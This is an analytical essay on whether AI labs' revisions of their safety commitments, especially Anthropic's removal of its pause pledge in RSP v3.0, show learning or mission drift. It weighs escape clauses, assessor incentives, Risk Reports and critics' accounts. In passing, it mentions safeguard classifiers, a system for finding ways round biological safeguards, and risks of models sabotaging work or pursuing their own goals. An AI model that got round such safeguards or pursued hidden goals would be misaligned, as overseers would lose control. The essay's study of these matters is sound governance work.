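# Telling honest changes of strategy from mission drift at AI safety labs

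## Three kinds of changed conduct and the problem of reading motives

A safety-focused AI lab is a company that builds advanced AI systems and gives the danger of such systems as a reason it exists. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known examples. OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who attribute the split mainly to a feeling that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough.

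Both companies have given reasons for building the technology they fear. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that safety research needs frontier models, which are models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety techniques work only on large models. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2018, writing that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough without technical leadership. Training a powerful model therefore does not breach either company's stated purpose, so an outsider has to look at the promises each company made about how it would build such models.

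Some of the labs' statements were broad. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models past a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards.

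Those plans grew into safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will test for and limit catastrophic risk from their models. Anthropic issued the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies. Frameworks usually include methods for identifying and assessing risk, capability thresholds, safeguards, pause commitments and rules on who decides.

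Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which are promises to have named safeguards in place if a model reaches a named capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If tests find that ability, the developer adds stronger security, controls on release and real-time monitoring. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that the company must delay if the safeguards are not ready, which is the harder part of the commitment. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards are not ready. Some frameworks also have an escape clause, which states in advance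 when the company may set a commitment aside.

Under its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols" if safeguards were late. Because of the quoted phrase, a reader could not be sure that the company had promised to pause at all.

### What the labs changed

Critics hold three kinds of change against the labs. The first is building frontier models after voicing restraint. Anthropic kept the first version of Claude for safety research in 2022, and now sells frontier models as a listed company worth more than $1 trillion. The second is publishing less. OpenAI described itself in 2018 as publishing most of its research, but withheld the size and training data of GPT-4 when it released that model in 2023. The third is weakening pledges, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling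 Policy in February 2026.

Revision alone proves little. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as a "living document", and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Some edits only tidy the prose, while a material change alters what a commitment requires, of whom, when, or with what consequence. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) turns this definition into a checklist for comparing versions, under which a change is material if it affects the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, the actor responsible, the strength of the obligation, the extent of disclosure or the consequence. Most of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment.

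It can be hard to tell whether a lab has dropped a pledge. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new statement of principles omits its earlier promise to step aside for a safer project. But the 2018 Charter, which contains that promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June.

### Four explanations for the same change

Nolan reports that some people are asking whether Anthropic has already betrayed its founding principles, though a company spokesperson told her "We remain true to our vision". Looking at the same record, the company's defenders see legitimate updating, which means changing conduct because new evidence or circumstances change what best serves an unchanged mission. Its critics see mission drift, in which an organisation's actual aims gradually shift away from its stated purpose, whether or not its members notice. Either could produce an identical announcement, and at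 least four different histories could lie behind it.

A lab may change its conduct because it has learned new facts. In 2019, OpenAI hesitated to release the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of its language model GPT-2 because it was unsure how they would affect society. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls this "a misplaced worry" and credits the episode with leading the company to its present strategy of releasing systems in steps and learning from their use.

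A lab may change its conduct because its circumstances have changed, even if its view of the danger has not. A company can follow a safety rule without falling far behind while its rivals follow similar ones, but it may fall behind once they stop. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for dropping its pause commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* he doubted that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*.

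The lab's goals may have changed. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit. This is only weak evidence that its goals changed, because a mission statement and the staff's work can each change without the other.

The promise may also never have been as firm as its audience believed. Karnofsky, who by 2026 was at Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the RSP, although it had been "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was binding itself. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote of the old policy. They add that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic has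 less to explain about the 2026 change than about why it had let a flattering misreading go uncorrected until then.

A company will rarely say it changed course because its goals changed. A lab that has drifted will cite new evidence or faster rivals, since those reasons are respectable and, in this industry, usually true to some degree. A lab that has honestly changed its strategy will cite the same reasons, so they do little to tell the two apart. Evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other.

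The causes also overlap. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so that it supports a conclusion one has an interest in reaching, and people often do this sincerely. They still need a justification that they and others can accept, so they seldom ignore evidence outright. Instead, they scrutinize the study that hurts their case more than the one that helps it, and stop looking when the answer suits them. Every fact they cite may be correct. Anthropic acknowledged something like this in 2023, when it wrote that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development" in expecting rapid progress. This was candid, but a lab can know that it may be biased without knowing which of its conclusions the bias has produced.

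Drift can happen without anyone reasoning badly. Zhu draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Vaughan put much of the blame on structural secrecy, which means that in an organisation of specialists, no team sees how all the deviations add up. The same could happen in an AI lab. The evaluation team might shorten a test, the policy team might raise a threshold, and the communications team might cut a table from a public document. Each team could have a sound reason for its own change, without anyone having decided that the company should be less careful.

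Motives are also hard to read when labs turn towards caution. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes nine hours on 12 September 2026 in which leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed slower development. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the episode was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation to their own advantage, or else an election-season stunt. Whether or not his suspicion is right, Sacks named a later action that would be evidence for or against it, which most commentary on motives does not do.

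### A testing rule that disappears

Suppose a lab has a rule that an outside team must get four weeks to test every new model before release. In May the lab deletes the rule, and in June it launches its most capable model so far. It says it dropped the rule because the outside tests merely duplicated its own.

Further facts would do more than the timing to separate the explanations. The timing looks bad, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that unexplained changes may matter particularly when they fall near high-stakes releases. But the weeks before a launch are also when a company finds out how burdensome its rules are, and a lab that releases a model every two months is almost always near a release.

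| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | A study, finished before the lab set its launch date, in which outside testers found nothing that the lab's own tests had missed | The study covers only older and much weaker models |
| Changed circumstances | A rival released a comparable model in April without outside tests, and the lab had said beforehand that its rule depended on rivals | The rival adopts outside testing in August, and the lab does not bring its rule back |
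| Changed goals | The launch date came first, safety staff objected, and the lab put nothing in the rule's place | The lab delays the same launch over another safety problem, at real cost |
| A promise never meant as binding | The original wording was "we aim to", and the lab had openly skipped the tests before | Recruiters and sales staff had presented the rule as a guarantee |

More than one row can be true. Suppose the study is sound, but an executive commissioned it only after learning that four weeks of outside testing would delay the launch until after a rival's. Nobody has lied, and the outside tests may well be redundant. One would still want to know whether the lab would have kept the rule and moved the date if the study had come out the other way. One can't learn that from the study, but might from how the lab handled earlier studies with inconvenient results.

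Most of these facts are known only inside the company. The public sees two versions of a document and perhaps a blog post. If the company's account of the revision does not identify the deletion, the change is a silent one, and outsiders may not know to ask about it. Outsiders can also judge the lab too harshly. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may simplify its public text while strengthening its internal practice, so the lab in this example might still be giving outside testers their four weeks even though it no longer promises to.

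### Who relies on the next promise

Altman wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". How much to trust that promise depends partly on why earlier promises changed, and several groups have to make that judgment whether or not they have good evidence.

Staff judge a lab's motives when they choose an employer. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community because of the company's founding mission, according to Nolan. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September 2026, warning that the company was behaving recklessly. If a lab drops a pause commitment, employees who joined partly because of it have already done work for the lab.

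For investors, a promise to pause is a promise to forgo revenue in some circumstances, so the share price ought to reflect whether the company would actually pause. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its November 2026 listing, so its shareholders cannot treat the subject as remote. Customers have relied on the pledges as well. Engadget describes the old commitment to stop training as a big part of Anthropic's pitch to businesses and consumers, and a business that builds its products on a lab's model may inherit operational and legal risks from it.

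Legislators have gone furthest in relying on the companies' own frameworks. Williams and Freund trace parts of California's and New York's AI laws, and of the EU's AI Act, to them. A lawmaker who sees a dropped pledge as honest learning may leave the next one voluntary, while one who sees it as drift will want penalties. Either can be wrong. If lawmakers punish every revision as a betrayal, companies will promise less and keep outdated rules, but if they accept every explanation, a company can drop any commitment that becomes inconvenient.

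## The case that the labs have learned

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is the most fully argued example of a lab explaining a change as learning. The case for it is that in 2023 Anthropic made promises about models nobody had yet built and relied on tests that barely existed. Over more than two years, some of those promises made its products safer, while others looked likely to achieve nothing or do harm. Anthropic kept what had worked and replaced the rest with goals it thought it could reach. On this account, its mission had not changed, and keeping a faulty plan would have served that mission badly.

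### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic based the first version loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, the graded precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic put its own models of the time at ASL-2, because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

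Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. It could release such a model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get the model to help cause a catastrophe.

The policy also set out how Anthropic would notice that a model was getting close to the dangerous level. It would run tests every time a model's effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method) grew fourfold. It aimed to make the tests trigger while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Because four is less than six, a model that fell just short of the trigger would be tested again before it became dangerous. If a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training, and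 it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to.

The policy only sketched ASL-4. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) wrote that this level might require assurance methods that were still unsolved research problems. It called the commitments its "current best guess" and expected to correct them quickly. Anyone who read the announcement knew that the policy would change, but not that Anthropic would drop its promise to pause.

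### An escape clause that grew

The 2023 text had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. Anthropic also said in a footnote that it would not treat other companies' language models as part of the background when judging how much risk a model added, because that could start a race to the bottom.

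In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic moved the clause into a footnote and widened it. The clause now applied if any frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own required safeguards, since its models would add little to the total danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate, but it no longer had to consult governments first. In 2023 Anthropic had refused to count rivals' behaviour as a reason to relax its rules, but now it could. Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 does not include the wider clause among the eleven changes it describes.

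Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended version 3.0 by writing that the policy always contained language allowing Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This fairly describes the text from October 2024, but it is generous to the 2023 version, where the clause covered only an extreme emergency, as Williams and Freund also point out.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

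In version 3.0 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and stopped specifying ASLs for models well beyond its current ones. It moved the requirement for security against theft by states out of its own commitments. It also merged two thresholds for automated AI research into one, close to the higher threshold. This removed a promise, tied to the lower threshold, to write an "affirmative case", a document explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic did not explain some of the smaller removals.

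Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, in force since May 2025, and now promises to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It also kept the officer responsible for the policy, a channel for anonymous reports of violations, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its procedures.

The new material starts with a table that lists, for each dangerous capability, what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ widely. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic thinks the industry should provide a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe with them. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, centralised logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and reports on the results. It says it cannot commit on its own to the measures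 it recommends for the industry.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap now sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company calls them "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its progress publicly. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report on its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In the report, it must state whether the benefits of going ahead justify the danger. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must get the report approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on policy changes.

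Outside review of these reports is required only when two conditions are met. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic must have cut so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions.

Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. In the current text, Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. It does not promise to delay if rivals are close behind and careless. Anthropic expects to face that situation, which the old pause commitment would have covered unless Anthropic invoked the escape clause.

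Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, without restoring the pause commitment. In version 3.1 it stated that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it, and said this had also been true of version 3.0. Version 3.2 gave the Trust power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, of July 2026, requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report, but lets it show the fully unredacted report to as few as 200 employees. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

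### Thresholds that tests could not settle

Anthropic's first reason for the rewrite is that its thresholds did not work as alarms. The company had hoped that when a model crossed one, it could add safeguards, show its evidence to governments and other labs, and persuade them to act too. That plan depended on knowing that a model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic wrote that by early 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. The company supported an extensive wet-lab trial, which tests practical laboratory work, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could not make a good enough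 case that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Automated research raised a similar problem. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two research thresholds, but added that ruling this out took judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped that threshold. Anthropic may have been retiring a measure that had stopped working, or removing a threshold shortly before it would have had to admit that a model had reached it. It had at least published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which included some of what an affirmative case would have contained.

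The measurement problem was real, and Anthropic had run into it before. When it reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety margin, and that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques, so it dropped the number. It also lengthened the time between rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. These are small changes made for specific reasons, and they look like ordinary learning.

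But ambiguity alone does not justify dropping a pause commitment, because the old policy already had a rule for doubtful cases. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that if it could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. It did so in 2025, which gave users stronger safeguards. But the plan to persuade others failed. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough for warnings to be believed. He expects a long period in which a lab can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous, and he fears that a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm. This counts against pausing only if a pause would have serious downsides and would not by itself make the world safer. Anthropic uses its next two reasons to argue that both are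 true.

### Safeguards and rivals that one company cannot control

Anthropic reports that it met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost. To comply, it built classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very like the policy. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate.

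He concludes from this that public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The next level of safeguards did not seem achievable to him. People generally understood it to mean protecting model weights against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to reach that level of security in time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic, such as releasing models only in very limited settings. The target was also too remote to help staff plan their work. They could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security a little and hope that the deadline moved.

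To illustrate the difficulty, Anthropic cites a report on model weights from RAND, an American research organisation. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define SL5 as the security level needed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers, and judge it "currently not possible". But Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry call for security roughly in line with SL4, one level down, and Williams and Freund identify SL4 as the standard that version 3.0 moved out of the company's commitments. SL4 may also be impractical for a company that wants to keep pace, but RAND's judgement about SL5 does not show that.

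The Roadmap is Karnofsky's answer to the problem of remote targets. He concedes it is an open question whether goals will have as much force once missing them no longer delays a model. One early result is encouraging. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways round its biological safeguards. But Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, and it had been moderately confident of success from the start. The Roadmap's value will be clearer once a goal conflicts with a product.

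Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on all developers' models together. If one company pauses and the others do not, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research or influence anyone. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Karnofsky adds that at least some companies close behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also suggests that a company at the front of a race is in the best position to propose that everyone slow down.

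The reasoning is coherent, but it holds only if rivals are close enough to take the lead and would be more dangerous in the lead than Anthropic. The second condition is Anthropic's favourable view of itself, and every competitor can think the same of itself. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so in February 2026 this part of the case was a forecast.

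A company could accept the forecast and still keep its promise until the forecast came true, then use the escape clause. Karnofsky considered this and did not think it obviously wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, the old safeguards and the new Roadmap. He also doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone, and thought other labs might instead learn that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient enough.

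Anthropic could still hold a model back after dropping the promise. Karnofsky wrote in February that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, though he could not define them well enough to commit to pausing. In November Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

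### Pressure on the people who judge the risk

Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that the old policy put pressure on the staff who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The policy had one threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme and another for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. If staff had declared either crossed, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down, a major sacrifice that Karnofsky thinks would have brought little public benefit. He describes the pressure to find that the models lacked these abilities, or that the safeguards were on track, as enormous. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure and expected it to grow as models improved.

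This could happen without anyone lying. Imagine an assessor who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a model has crossed the threshold. She will report that figure if little depends on it. But if her report would stop the company from training new models, her colleagues will ask for another test or question her interpretation of the threshold. Some of their questions will be good, but they would not have asked them about a result that let the company continue.

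Version 3.0 addresses this by letting Anthropic say in a Risk Report that a danger is high without automatically triggering a pause, so its staff have less reason to understate it. The Risk Report is supposed to describe the risk, whatever it is, while the old safeguards report had to argue that the company met a standard. Safety rules in general face this problem, because a severe penalty for reporting a hazard makes people slow to report it.

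The drawback of the remedy is that an honest warning may change nothing. Williams and Freund expect that if Anthropic called the risk unacceptably high and released the model anyway, the public would react less strongly than if a company broke a promise to pause. Another remedy would have kept the penalty but let outsiders make the judgment, since they would lose nothing if Anthropic had to stop. Karnofsky replies that suitable outsiders are hard to find. No established organisation did this work when he wrote, and many possible reviewers have social ties to Anthropic's staff or might hope for donations from them. Anthropic would also struggle to answer an unreasonable reviewer in public, because the evidence would be confidential.

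Anthropic made review compulsory very late, only after the company concludes that its own model is highly capable. This brings back some of the old problem, because assessors still have a reason to hesitate before declaring that threshold crossed, though a weaker one than before. The threshold has also been hard to define. Anthropic rewrote its definition in versions 3.1 and 3.4, and admitted in the later revision that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The Trust's new power to request a review helps, because the Trust does not have to wait for the declaration.

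Karnofsky makes a good case that the rule was distorting people's work. But if the prospect of a pause could bias the staff's judgment about whether a model had crossed a threshold, it could also have biased the company's judgment about whether to keep the rule. His argument therefore gives outsiders a reason to want someone other than Anthropic to confirm that removing the rule was right.

### Two outside reviewers who changed their minds

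Williams and Freund assessed version 3.0 on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, though the views were their own. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because they thought Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks if it had no pause commitment. They became more positive as they studied the details.

Williams and Freund reached their view partly by comparing Anthropic's options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but it believed that doing so would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, but then it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer something in return. Williams and Freund preferred the last option.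 They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought the change gave up less than it appeared to. They also valued the Risk Reports, especially for covering models that a company uses internally and has not released.

They have substantial reservations. They worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return. They note that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, and they complain that Anthropic will largely be evaluating itself. They also argue that if the underlying problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it was. The company has since moved in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he outlines legislation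 that would require audits and slow the most advanced work.

The comparison that persuaded them shows that version 3.0 was better than an unworkable promise, but not that it was the best replacement. They themselves point out that Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases any model above a certain level. Anthropic could therefore have dropped the unconditional pause and still bound itself more tightly than version 3.0 does, without falling far behind.

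### Which reasons were new in 2026

If Anthropic changed its policy because it learned something, then it knew things in 2026 that it did not know in 2023. Readers can check this in Anthropic's own documents for each reason it gave for the change.

| Reason | What was already known in 2023 | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold | Anthropic called such testing a "nascent area of research" and expected disagreement about the threats | Models stayed in the doubtful range for months, and a laboratory trial did not resolve the question |
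| One company cannot reach the highest safeguards | Anthropic expected security against states to need new research and several years of planning | ASL-3 proved feasible, while the next thresholds looked as little as two years away |
| Rivals would not pause | Anthropic foresaw that labs might excuse themselves by pointing at each other, and ruled the excuse out | Governments moved slowly, and Anthropic came to expect that rivals would exploit a pause |
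| Assessors feel pressure to find no danger | Anyone could have predicted it from the size of the penalty | Karnofsky felt it as models approached the higher thresholds |

The security reason was the least new. Anthropic consulted the RAND researchers while writing its first policy. Nevo and colleagues published an interim report in 2023 and thanked Karnofsky for contributing to the final one. Karnofsky says that when he first promoted such policies, he already believed security against states would be unachievable if powerful AI came soon, but thought it was still worth agreeing on the goal and working out the rest later. Yet in May 2025, Anthropic still said in version 2.2 that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment" and advance planning. Karnofsky had by then been pushing for a rewrite for about three months. People in a large organisation can disagree,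 but the public had access only to the view in the policy.

Anthropic lists an anti-regulatory political climate among the three things that together made the old policy unworkable. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, agrees about the climate but says it did not prompt the revision, because for some time he had not expected sufficient regulation. He puts design flaws first. Both accounts can be honest, but a reader who took the February announcement to mean that the company had recently been disappointed by events in Washington would have misunderstood at least Karnofsky's reasons.

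The argument for learning is stronger where the evidence could only come from using the policy. Nobody could have known in 2023 that a model would pass nearly every quick biology test and still leave experts unsure whether it was dangerous, or which safeguards a public deadline would actually produce. People might have predicted the pressure on assessors, but they had to use the policy to see how it affected their colleagues. Outsiders have only Karnofsky's word for how strong that pressure was, but his account is more believable because it is unflattering to his employer.

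These lessons explain why Anthropic would want a different policy better than they explain why it promised so much in the first place. Karnofsky accepts part of the blame for those promises, and says he would have pressed for a much less ambitious design in 2023 if he had known how hard it would be for people to accept revisions.

They also don't explain the timing of the change. Karnofsky pushed for it for about a year and wishes it had come sooner. He thought that abandoning the commitment at the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal to other labs, and he believed that moment might be fairly near. That is a sensible reason to act early, but it also means that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause just as keeping it was becoming likely to hurt the company. A company that only wanted to avoid that harm would have chosen the same time.

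## The case that commercial pressure has changed the mission

Anthropic's critics object that the company gained recruits and goodwill from its promises, then found respectable reasons to drop them as commercial pressure made them harder to keep. They direct this charge mainly at Anthropic because it has done the most to present itself as the careful lab. Few of them think it should have kept every promise simply because it had made it.

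### What staff told outsiders about the pledge

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the AI safety community debates, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) bound the company. He had gone to them because he believed Anthropic had broken a promise not to push AI capabilities forward, which many employees disputed. In almost every conversation, he says, they contrasted that vague promise with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold Anthropic to.

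Habryka wrote this in reply to Karnofsky, who had accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding itself in advance. Habryka says employees told him, at most, that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned what worked. He says nobody told him that the policy applied only if other companies adopted something similar, and he argues that Anthropic could have written that condition down if it meant it. From October 2024 the policy did contain a clause about rivals, so a careful reader had some warning, but the employees who vouched for the policy apparently did not mention the clause.

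Habryka made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he had found clear and consistent. Another participant disagreed and pointed to Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In it, Karnofsky described delaying a model until its safeguards were ready, but he did not add that rivals must delay too. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected such commitments to work by leading to regulation. In the same paper, he had also suggested an escape clause for cases where a less careful developer was close to building a more capable model.

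Aysja Johnson, another critic in the discussion, rejected the idea that dropping the pause was a natural revision of a living document. She wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then commitments, which many had seen as the whole point of the policy. She said the change broke a meaningful promise, and that people had made career decisions because of it.

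Karnofsky replied that he would never have agreed that only the details would change. Other large projects he had worked on had ended up almost unrecognisable from the original pitch, and he thought a completely new kind of risk policy would probably change as much. He was also surprised by how few critics could say who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of it, though he guessed that their claims contained some truth. The main example he had seen was a quotation from Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its alignment work, defending the policy as clear about when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger says he was describing the text as it stood and had not ruled out changes to it.

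Critics have only partly met Karnofsky's challenge. Habryka reports how many conversations he had and what people said in them, but does not name the employees. Another critic, asked about similar private assurances, said it seemed bad form to identify the people who had given them. Withholding names is considerate, but it leaves readers with one side's memory of private conversations. Johnson's case would be considerably stronger if someone could show that they had turned down another job because of the pledge.

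Even with better evidence, the reliance argument would show only that Anthropic owed something to the people who trusted it, not that the company's aims had changed, because a company can break a promise for the sake of its mission. But the argument does reveal an incentive that could produce drift. A pledge to pause brings in recruits and goodwill as soon as a company announces it, and places little burden on the company until a dangerous model arrives. A company that can withdraw the pledge at that point keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the burden.

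Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the argument about trust most fully in April 2026. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old policy, which he thought much better than quietly editing the text just before a release. But he argued that a company with a good reason for breaking a promise must still accept the consequences. He thought Anthropic had made it harder for others to trust it and for labs and governments to coordinate. He concluded that Anthropic now offered only statements of intent, so outsiders must decide whether they trust its leaders' judgment. This is slightly too strong, since Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its rivals do, although it could rewrite that promise too.

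In October's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) also credited the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost and having a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considered that culture inadequate.

### An earlier assurance about second-best models

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, published a long compilation of complaints against Anthropic in November 2025. Its central story predates the RSP. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talks with Dario Amodei believing the company had committed not to advance the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled a similar conversation in October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones to the public, to avoid speeding up the race. Samin adds that Nishad Singh, a former executive at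 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another early investor, had the same impression.

In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier. When someone later raised Moskovitz's belief with a group of employees, some replied that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, but was something the company had generally been trying to do at the time.

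Perhaps the investors inferred more than Amodei said, or he spoke loosely, or he later changed his mind. Or he may have chosen words that would reassure an important backer without binding the company. One of the commenters Samin quotes argues that people deciding how far to trust Amodei's next assurance do not need to know which of these happened, because most of them are reasons for caution. That is sensible advice for an investor, but it does not help distinguish mission drift from learning, because only some of these explanations involve a change of aims.

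A sceptic in a related exchange pointed out that an "impression" is much weaker than a commitment. It could come from wishful thinking in the AI safety community, including among its members at Anthropic. Because three men gave similar accounts, the impression is less likely to be one listener's mistake. But they shared some hopes for the company and could all have made the same mistake.

Samin also describes severance agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising Anthropic or revealing that they had agreed not to. OpenAI's similar agreements became public in May 2024, and Anthropic addressed its own in July, after Habryka wrote about them. An Anthropic co-founder called the old terms ambiguous, but Samin disputes this, citing former employees who say the terms were explicit. Such agreements make drift harder to detect, because former staff are among the few people who can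 compare what leaders said internally with what they told the public.

One reader accepted that some of this conduct was shady, but complained that Samin was trying more to lower trust in Anthropic than to work out what had happened. The reader wrote that a fair inquiry would consider that lab leaders sometimes need to change their minds. The complaint has merit, because a list of bad episodes cannot show how often the company behaved well.

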